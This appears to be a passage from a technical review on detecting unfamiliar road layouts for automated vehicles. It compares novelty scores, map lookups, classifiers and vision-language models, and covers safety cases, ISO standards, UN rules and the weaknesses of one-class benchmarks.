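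Whether a stop is worth its risk depends on precision. In the example with 585 alarms, 495 stops would be unnecessary and 90 would happen on novel roads. For the stops to do more good than harm, each of the 90 would have to prevent more than 5.5 times the harm that an unnecessary stop causes. If perception would fail on only 30% of the novel images, the required ratio rises to about 21.

Slowing down is much less risky than stopping, so it makes sense to use several thresholds. A moderately high average could reduce the car's speed, while only a very high and persistent one would trigger a handover or a stop. The thresholds could also depend on the situation. Ferreira and colleagues cite work showing that an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles, and they suggest using such analyses to design more specific monitors. On an empty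 residential street at 20 km/h, the car may only need to record an unfamiliar layout for later.

### Looking up the road type on a map

If a car knows its position and its map contains the road type, it can recognise a living street without a novelty score. The software looks up the type and checks it against the list of permitted ones. Nobody has to calibrate a threshold, the weather doesn't affect the result, and the car can check the whole route before it sets off. Dario and colleagues note that rule-based checks like this can be verified and certified, which is much harder for a learned score.

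The lookup fails when the map is wrong or out of date. If a town turned a residential street into a living street last month, the old entry may still permit the car to drive there. Roadworks that shift the lanes usually leave the road type unchanged, so the check would pass even with an up-to-date map. A position error of a few metres may also be enough for a car on a service road to retrieve the entry for the highway beside it.

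A list of types also leaves out differences within a type, such as the added lane on the A9. If nobody thought of a layout when drawing up the list, mappers will assign it to the nearest existing type. A novelty score computed from the map's geometry can catch both cases, but it inherits the map's errors and omissions.

Dario and colleagues found a similar limit in one of their aircraft monitors, which compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. Adding fog or noise to the images did not change these measurements, so the monitor could not detect the altered images.

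### Training a road-type classifier

A classifier trained on labelled photographs of each road type identifies the type from the camera image, so it can recognise a new living street that the map still shows as residential. For types with many examples, it should usually do better than a novelty score, because it learns which differences matter and can ignore others, such as weather and palm trees.

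A standard classifier has to choose one of its classes, even if none fits. Suppose its classes are highway, rural road and city street, and it computes raw scores of 1, 0.5 and 3 for an image of a living street. The usual softmax formula turns each raw score *z* into a probability,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / ∑ exp(*z*ⱼ),

which gives 11%, 7% and 82%. The car would then be fairly confident that it was on a city street. Adding a class called "other" helps only if the training images include enough kinds of other road. Engineers can also train the classifier to refuse uncertain images, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that any change to such a built-in refusal requires retraining the whole model.

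Early results on BDD100K showed that even the listed types can be hard to tell apart, although newer networks may well do better. Roadworks are another gap, since a highway with shifted lanes still has the type "highway".

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and written instructions, and answers in words. Engineers can describe a new road feature to it in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can recognise the elements of an ODD without training for the task.

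They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 concepts. The concepts comprise 96 elements of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 other conditions that can cause trouble, such as signs that are hard to read. The images come from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly in daylight. Each has one label, for its main concept, and the measure is recall, the share of images for which the model names that concept. The researchers first compared different instructions for one model, GPT-4o. Five of the nine versions show the main differences:

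| Instructions | Text tokens per image | Times the image is sent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of all concepts | 1,371 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Check the first answer again | 2,793 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Name the street type first | 372 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Five separate "experts" | 2,117 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Five "experts" with step-by-step reasoning | 24,460 | 5 | 0.73 |

Each "expert" is a separate request that covers its own part of the list, such as the markings. With the best instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller Molmo-72B 0.45.

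The result for naming the street type first is the most relevant to unfamiliar roads. The model chose a street type and could then report only concepts that suit it, so a wrong street type ruled out the right concept. Ünal and colleagues blame this chain of errors for the low recall. The instructions were also by far the shortest, which may have contributed. Either way, it is risky to let a guess about the road type limit what else the car can detect.

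Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a model used on its own in a car, because a missed condition could let the system switch on where it is unsafe. They recommend the models for offline tasks, such as checking a route in advance. The test was also fairly easy, since people had picked images that show each concept clearly. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

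Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so the researchers checked for them on Mapillary Vistas, a street-image dataset with fewer, more common classes. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its detections were correct. A false detection could make the car treat a permitted road as forbidden, and the paper warns that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard.

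At 10 images a second, the best instructions would also need about 245,000 text tokens a second, not counting the images. A car could query the model far less often, since road types rarely change from one second to the next. Repeating the question on three images of the same street will often produce the same mistake, so the chance of missing a concept all three times will be higher than the 2% (0.27³) expected if the answers were independent.

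The model can only report concepts on its list. Adding a concept is easy, but someone must think of it first. An engineer could instead ask an open-ended question, such as what is unusual about the road, but the answer would depend on what was usual in the model's training data, which may differ from what the car's perception system learned.

A novelty score needs no list, which is its main advantage over all three alternatives. But it does not identify what it has detected, and it can miss a forbidden road that looks familiar, as it partly did on the stretch after the A9. Using a map for the listed types and a novelty score for everything else would cover more cases than either alone. However, if either can raise the alarm, their false alarms largely add together.

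### The score in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers break its requirements down to single components, then monitor during operation whether the design assumptions still hold. They also call for an update strategy that sets out in advance how to react to an alert, judge its impact and fix the cause. For an unfamiliar road, this might mean slowing down at once, reviewing the scene within a week and excluding the road until the system has passed a test there.

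Dario and colleagues use a separate monitor for each of the three meanings of "unfamiliar" described at the start. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, an OOD monitor checks for unusual inputs within the ODD, and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs of error inside the network or in its output.

They tested all three on the 2,212 runway images, 20.2% of which led to an error by the detector. The shares below follow from their published rates:

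| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Safe images rejected, as share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 31.1% |

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so catching half of them is only a small improvement. The ODD and OOD monitors barely beat chance in this test, while the OMS monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. The OOD monitor responded strongly to corrupted images, but with light noise it rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the detector still handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many safe inputs to be ready for safety-critical use. Their OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and one with a better score might do better, but a safety case for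 unfamiliar roads would still need to compare it with random rejection.

A learned novelty score brings a further difficulty, because the monitor itself then needs a safety argument. Christensen and colleagues leave neural networks out of their method for this reason, since a learned detector would require its own training, its own assurance and even its own ODD. Instead, they place a bell-shaped function around each recorded operating condition and combine their values:

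*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*)).

Here *α*ᵢ(*x*) is close to 1 if condition *x* is near recorded condition *i*, and close to 0 if far away. Two neighbours with values of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Condition *x* belongs to the ODD if the result reaches the calibrated threshold. The same data always produce the same boundary, which makes the method easier to audit. The method works on measured parameters rather than images. For roads, these could be the number of lanes, the radius of a bend and the distance to the next junction, but someone would have to choose them.

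### ISO standards

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as a crash caused by an unfamiliar road. Under the 2022 edition, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and work to reduce the risk from the hazardous ones, including those still unknown. A novelty score used after a drive suits this purpose well because it helps engineers identify unknown scenarios, which they can then test. However, a high score alone doesn't show that an unusual roundabout is what the standard calls a triggering condition, because the roundabout must also lead the particular system to behave dangerously.

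Ünal and colleagues, citing ISO 21448 among other sources, write that an automated driving system should switch on only within its declared ODD. They add that it should refuse to start, or promptly begin a safe fallback, if it meets conditions in which it may not work reliably, such as a road without markings. It therefore needs a way to detect those conditions, which could be a map, a classifier, a novelty score or a combination.

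ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD that includes road types. A manufacturer can use it to state that a system may drive only on highways. It gives engineers a common vocabulary for the map lookup and the vision-language check, but a novelty score may flag a layout that the taxonomy has no term for.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles throughout their life, including their data and their monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO has to review after a few years. A safety case should name the edition of each of these documents it relies on, because later editions may change the requirements.

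### Type approval

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries under the first text recognise one another's approvals, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The second includes the United States, Canada and China but provides no such recognition. Neither text covers driver-assistance systems.

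The secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, whereas WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about one month after adoption. The January date seems more reliable because it comes from a named official. If it is right, the rules have been adopted but are not yet in force as of October 2026.

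Manufacturers will have to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system, record safety-relevant data and report on performance after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the drafting, the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. None of these accounts mentions a novelty score. A manufacturer that uses one would have to justify the threshold, the false-alarm rate and the car's response in its own safety case.

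GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a draft amendment from May 2026 that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which emphasises the state the car should reach. *ADS* also lists a June proposal under which manufacturers would describe how the system responds to failures, for example by a fallback, redundant components or switching off automated functions. They would also document the limits of their simulation tools, which matters for unfamiliar roads because a simulator can only test layouts that someone has built into it.

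Detailed guidance on defining an ODD and reporting critical events was still a draft in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) mentions a plan to restructure the draft for a meeting in September. National rules may go further. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

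## What comparing one known road type with the rest can show

A manufacturer that relies on a novelty score in its safety case needs evidence that the score detects unfamiliar roads. Much of the published evidence for road layouts comes from one-class comparisons, in which one class counts as known and all others as novel. The 2020 and 2021 experiments on infrastructure images used highways as the known class.

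In 2020, Wurst and colleagues cautioned that they assumed highways should be easy to tell from most other roads anyway, and that they had defined the classes only to check the method. In 2021, Wurst and colleagues noted that such a test covers only the "class oriented scale", so they also measured how much neighbouring images look alike. The 2020 caveat deserves more weight than the one sentence the paper gives it, because an engineer who tests a highway system usually knows already which roads are highways, and the hard part is finding the few unusual ones among thousands of ordinary ones.

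### Why an easy comparison can miss an unusual highway

If *s* is the novelty score, the AUC in the highway comparison estimates

*P*(*s*(other road) > *s*(highway)).

To fill gaps in a catalogue of highway tests, an engineer needs a high value of a different probability,

*P*(*s*(unusual highway) > *s*(ordinary highway)).

A novelty score can separate highways from other road types and still miss an unfamiliar highway layout. Suppose the score depends only on the number of lanes and is higher for roads with fewer lanes. If the ordinary highways all have six lanes and the other roads all have two, the AUC is 1. But a highway with an added seventh lane gets the lowest novelty score of all. The comparison cannot reveal this fault because the seven-lane highway still belongs to the known road type.

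The labels can also lower a score's AUC when it ranks images correctly, as in the invented example of seven images. Suppose 5% of the highway images show unusual layouts, and a good score ranks them above half of the rural and city images. The AUC then falls by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The five best combinations of encoder and score in the 2021 paper have AUCs between 0.954 and 0.959. This difference of 0.005 is too small to choose between them if the labels alone could shift the AUC by five times as much.

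The comparison is still useful as a minimum requirement, since a score that fails to distinguish living streets from highways will probably miss subtler differences too. The added lane on the A9 is more encouraging, but one example is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

### Scores that rank highways as more novel

On raw pixels, three of the five detectors in the 2021 paper ranked the roads the wrong way round, although they had only highways as known data:

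| Detector on raw pixels | AUC | AUC if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ABOD | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| ULEF | 0.612 | 0.388 |
| LOF | 0.446 | 0.554 |
| One-class SVM | 0.247 | 0.753 |
| Isolation forest | 0.196 | 0.804 |

An AUC of 0.196 means that in about four out of five pairs, the isolation forest gave the highway a higher novelty score than the rural or city road. The pixels therefore contain plenty of information about the road type, but the forest ranks the types in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.804, higher than f-AnoGAN (0.758) and ABOD on features learned without the triplet loss (0.784). But we would need labelled examples of novel roads to know that the ranking should be reversed.

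The paper doesn't explain these results, but one possible cause is that images of small roads are simpler. At two pixels per lane, a straight highway with three lanes each way covers about 768 of the 4,096 pixels, while a street with one lane each way covers about 256 and leaves the rest black.

An isolation forest picks pixels at random and splits the images by their brightness there. Suppose a pixel lies on the grey road in 20 of 100 highway images and is black in the other 80. A new image that is grey at that pixel joins the group of 20, and one that is black joins the group of 80. A narrow street is black at most pixels, so it keeps landing in the larger group and takes many splits to isolate, and the forest scores it as familiar. A wide highway lands in the smaller group more often, so the forest scores it as more novel.

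The same error can occur whenever the known data vary more than the novel data. Suppose a measurement has the same average for known and novel roads, but a standard deviation of 2 for known roads and 1 for novel ones. If both distributions are normal and the score is the distance from the average, a novel road scores higher than a known one in only 30% of pairs. With ten such independent measurements combined into one distance, the figure falls to 2%.

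Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, describe a similar effect in photographs. They report average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each truly novel image when all images are ranked from most to least novel. If the two novel images in a set rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%.

Ahmed and Courville's simplest detector modelled the colours of individual pixels in CIFAR-10 and used no information about objects. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, it reached 99.8% when the photographs were shrunk to size but only 58.1% when they were cropped. Measuring only the amount of edges in each image gave about 87.5% on the crops, most of which were patches of uniform colour and texture. Ahmed and Courville believe that such images fall within the range of the more varied known ones and so get a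 high likelihood from the detector. The foggy highway images in Kratz's thesis, which were easier to redraw than sunny ones, may be another case of this.

Two checks could test this explanation for roads. The first is to use the number of non-black pixels as a novelty score and see whether its AUC is also far below 0.5. The second is to make city streets the known class and highways the novel one. If simplicity is the cause, the isolation forest should then perform well without changes to the algorithm. The 2020 and 2021 papers include neither check.

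The encoder's learned features also have to include how much of the image is road, because the decoder needs that information to redraw the image. Part of the AUC of 0.956 could therefore come from the width of the road rather than from an unfamiliar layout.

### Leaving out one group at a time

In the *Expert-LaSTS* experiments, Wurst and colleagues used a test that does not depend on one choice of known class. They removed one group of scenarios from the base set, used ABOD to measure how novel that group looked compared with all the others, and repeated this for every group. They did so at three levels of detail: broad road categories such as highways and roundabouts, 704 different lane graphs, and 2,330 combinations of graph and route. The AUCs were:

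| Representation | Categories | Lane graphs | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended version | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| Negatives only from other categories | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| Negatives only from the same category | 0.821 | 0.873 | 0.871 |
| No reconstruction loss | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| Classifier | 0.975 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Raw input | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.487 |

The lane-graph level comes closest to what an engineer needs. When the researchers remove one highway graph from the base set, the other highways stay in it, so detecting the removed graph means distinguishing it from roads of its own type. The AUC of 0.919 is therefore better evidence that the method can detect unusual layouts than any comparison of highways with streets.

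The result is still weaker than it looks. As in 2021, the encoder had trained on the roads that the test treats as novel. It had also been trained to separate scenarios using the same lane graphs that define the test groups. A plain classifier trained to recognise the same graphs and routes reaches 0.885, so much of the performance may come from these labels. The average can also hide complete failures. If all 704 groups count equally, 100 could be at chance level while the other 604 average 0.988.

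The table shows that a coarse test can favour a detector that is worse at recognising fine differences, the same trade-off as in the clustering results. When the researchers drew negative examples only from other categories instead of at random, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 0.9% to 0.1% for categories but rose from 8.1% to 13.4% for lane graphs. A developer who tested only categories would choose this version, even though it is worse at finding an unusual roundabout among ordinary ones.

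Removing the reconstruction loss has the opposite effect, lowering the AUC slightly for categories but raising it from 0.919 to 0.943 for lane graphs. The drawback, as in the 2021 model, is that neighbouring scenarios look less alike.

Using negatives from the same category gives an AUC of only 0.873 for lane graphs, although such negatives seem best suited to teaching fine differences. The model must also distinguish the missing graph from roads in other categories, which this version never learned to do. Random negatives give the model some training in both distinctions.

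The raw input gives chance results at all three levels, although ABOD reached 0.700 on raw pixels when highways were the only known class. The two tests use different images, and the raw input here also includes the car's path, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect if raw scores mostly reflect how simple an image is. When each group is treated as novel in turn, some are simpler than the rest and some are more complex, so results above and below chance tend to cancel out.

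### Gaps in the road experiments

All the main experiments use roads in and around Ingolstadt and the rest of Upper Bavaria, which follow the same German design rules. Wurst's lower AUC for Saarland suggests that the method loses some accuracy even elsewhere in Germany. Accuracy may fall more for unusual layouts than for broad categories, because detecting unusual layouts depends on smaller differences.

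Overlapping map tiles probably make the highway comparison easier. If two map nodes lie 30 m apart along a straight road, their 100 m boxes share 70% of their area. The base set therefore contains near-copies of many known highway images, but rarely of rural or city images. This lowers the scores of the known images and raises the AUC, much as neighbouring video frames did in Kratz's camera experiment. Using known images from a highway with no tiles in the base set would be a fairer test.

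The route results are also limited because all the driving in *Expert-LaSTS* comes from the SUMO simulator. Real drivers probably vary more in how they brake, drift within a lane or hesitate before an exit, so a detector may not reliably distinguish an unfamiliar route from ordinary variation on a familiar one. The researchers leave recorded drives to later work.

None of the experiments fixes a threshold in advance, and the AUC says surprisingly little about what would happen at one. Two extreme cases with an AUC of 0.956 show this:

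- In the first, 4.4% of highways score higher than every novel road, and all other highways score lower than every novel road. A threshold that accepts 95% of highways rejects every novel road, so FPR95 is 0%.
- In the second, 88% of novel roads score just below the threshold but above all the accepted highways, and the remaining 12% score above every highway. The AUC is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 = 0.956, but FPR95 is 88%.

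Real scores should fall somewhere between these cases, but the published AUCs do not reveal where.

### The wider criticism of one-class benchmarks

Ahmed and Courville discourage tests that treat one category as known and many others as novel. They argue that people who need a one-class detector usually want to find subtle variations of the same thing, but these tests use very different categories. Their criticism applies to the highway comparison, which tests whether a detector can tell a highway from something as different as a living street, rather than from a highway with an odd merging lane.

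They recommend training on all classes but one, testing whether the missing class looks novel, and repeating this for every class. This removes many of the easy cues. Their pixel-colour detector, which had reached 99.8% on shrunken scene photographs, had an average precision of only 11.2% when the novel images were a missing class of CIFAR-10. Guessing would give about 10%, since each class makes up a tenth of the images. Using a classifier's lack of confidence as the score gave 34.9% on average, but results ranged from 14.1% for cars to 49.1% for deer, so testing only one missing class could be misleading.

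They also tested finer distinctions, for example by leaving out one of ten types of car from ImageNet. The confidence score averaged 21.5%, again against 10% for guessing, and only 11.1% for ambulances. Finding an unusual highway among other highways is more like this task than like telling a car from a deer.

The highway comparison is reasonable for a developer who has only highway recordings, and therefore one known class, and who wants to know when the car has left the highway. Streets and rural roads are then the right novel examples. However, a map lookup does the same job as the score with much less effort.

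Researchers often call novel inputs "near" if they resemble the known data and "far" if they do not. For a highway system, an unusual merging lane is near and a living street is far. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to object detectors and found that they located near objects more easily than far ones, but mistook near objects for known ones more often. Good results on far examples may therefore be weak evidence of good results on near ones, for roads as well as objects.

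### Is distance from the known data the right measure?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better benchmarks cannot fix methods based on a classifier trained only on known classes. A distance score measures whether an image's features are far from those in the training data, while the user wants to know whether the image comes from a different distribution. The two can differ because training encourages the classifier to learn only features that help it separate the known classes.

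In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and a score based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.537. In *Expert-LaSTS*, roundabouts were separated less well when the negative examples came only from other categories, which looks like a milder version of the same problem.

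Even when the features contain the difference between known and novel images, a distance score may miss it because irrelevant features outweigh it. Li and colleagues selected the combinations of features that best separated the known images from a particular set of novel images. This raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the selection required access to the novel images, and the best selection for one novel dataset made detection worse on others. Similarly, the number of lanes may separate streets from highways very well but be useless for detecting an unusual exit.

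A one-dimensional example from the paper shows why this matters for one-class comparisons. Suppose the known and novel values follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. One detector fits the known data correctly, treats values far from 0 as novel, and has an AUC of 0.855. A second detector places its bell curve far to the left of all the data. It describes the known values very badly, but its score rises from left to right, and its AUC is higher, at 0.921.

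If the novel values averaged −2 instead, the correct detector would still reach 0.855, but the second would drop to 0.079. For roads, the value could measure how much narrower a road is than a typical highway. The second detector would score better in a comparison with city streets, but it would rate an unusually wide highway as very familiar.

Li and colleagues consider several possible remedies, but find none of them sufficient:

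- **Larger networks** help, but slowly. The researchers trained a linear classifier on both known and novel features as a stand-in for the best possible score. Even with the features of a very large DINOv2 network, its AUC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on difficult novel images. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better.
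- **An extra class for "anything else"** works only if its training examples resemble the novel inputs. A network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes learned "anything else" from cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as novel, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- **Training for low confidence on examples of novel data** improved detection on most of their tests. However, it lowered the network's accuracy on altered images of known objects by more than 10%, which is a serious cost for a system that should cope with rain or a new camera.
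- **Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters**, for example with several networks, becomes less useful as the known data grow. The uncertainty shrinks, but the novel inputs are just as novel as before.

The criticism applies only partly to the road experiments. The encoder for infrastructure images was trained to separate the lane graphs of many road types, which favours learning differences that a highway classifier could ignore. An encoder trained on Bavarian roads should do well on layouts that resemble some of them, but the result with cups and skyscrapers suggests that it may be less reliable on kinds of junction that Bavaria does not have.

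Distance may also be the right measure for choosing tests. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ strongly from the rest, even if they come from the same distribution. An odd merging lane on the A9 belongs to the distribution of Bavarian highways, but it is still worth testing if the catalogue contains nothing like it. The criticism is stronger in a moving car, because neither distance nor distribution determines whether the perception system will work.

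### Designing a better test

The highway comparison holds fixed several conditions that a better test should vary. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) built a large collection of benchmarks that differ in how hard the anomalies are to detect, how rare they are, how closely they cluster, and how relevant the features are. The 2020 highway comparison adds each novel road on its own, so it covers only the rarity and clustering that suit a local score best.

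A test for unusual highways could proceed as follows:

1. Train the encoder on roads from one region. Take the base set from highways in a second region, and hold back other whole highways there as known test images, so that no test image overlaps with the base set.
2. Choose the rare layouts before computing any scores. Lane graphs can supply candidates, such as added lanes, exits on the unusual side or a merge directly after an exit. Check each one against an aerial photograph to exclude map errors, and remove similar layouts from the encoder's training data and the base set.
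3. Compare each rare layout with ordinary highways that have the same number of lanes and a similar share of road pixels. A score then gains little from measuring how wide the road is.
4. Set the threshold on a further group of known highways, then report the false alarms and misses at that threshold. Average precision at a realistic share of novel roads would be a useful addition to the AUC.
5. Add 1, 10 and 100 images of the same rare layout to the data, to see when the score starts to treat the layout as normal.
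6. Repeat the test with city streets as the known type and unusual streets as novel, in case the result depends on the properties of highways.

Every learned score should have to beat trivial ones on the same images, such as mean brightness and the numbers of white pixels, edges and lanes. The researchers should report each trivial score's AUC twice, first counting high values as unfamiliar and then low values, because a score with an AUC of 0.2 separates the road types as well as one with 0.8 once its direction is reversed. If mean brightness reached 0.80 and a neural network 0.82, the network would have added very little. The same table should include the direct comparison of lane graphs, suggested earlier as a missing baseline.

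The number of rare layouts will limit how precise the result is. If a score flags 24 of 30 independent places, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Narrowing this to five percentage points on either side would take roughly 250 places. One German region may not have that many highways with odd merges, but OpenStreetMap covers the whole world, and its images take little effort to produce.

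The researchers should measure perception error as a second, separate outcome. This requires camera recordings from some of the same places and a lane detector or mapping network trained on ordinary highways. They could then compare the model's errors at the rare layouts with its errors at the matched ordinary ones. Matching matters here too, because wide highways may be harder to map even when their layout is ordinary.

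The error measure has to include what the network misses. Montoya and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark for object detectors left out images in which a detector found nothing. For one detector trained on BDD100K, this excluded 59% of the images in one novel dataset. They therefore added measures such as the share of unknown objects that a detector finds and the share that it mistakes for known ones. A lane detector needs similar measures. If it draws four of ten lane lines correctly and omits the other six, a measure that counts only wrong predictions will show no error.

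The two outcomes could well differ. If perception fails on layouts that the score does not flag, the features probably leave out something the perception system depends on, and changing the threshold is unlikely to fix that.
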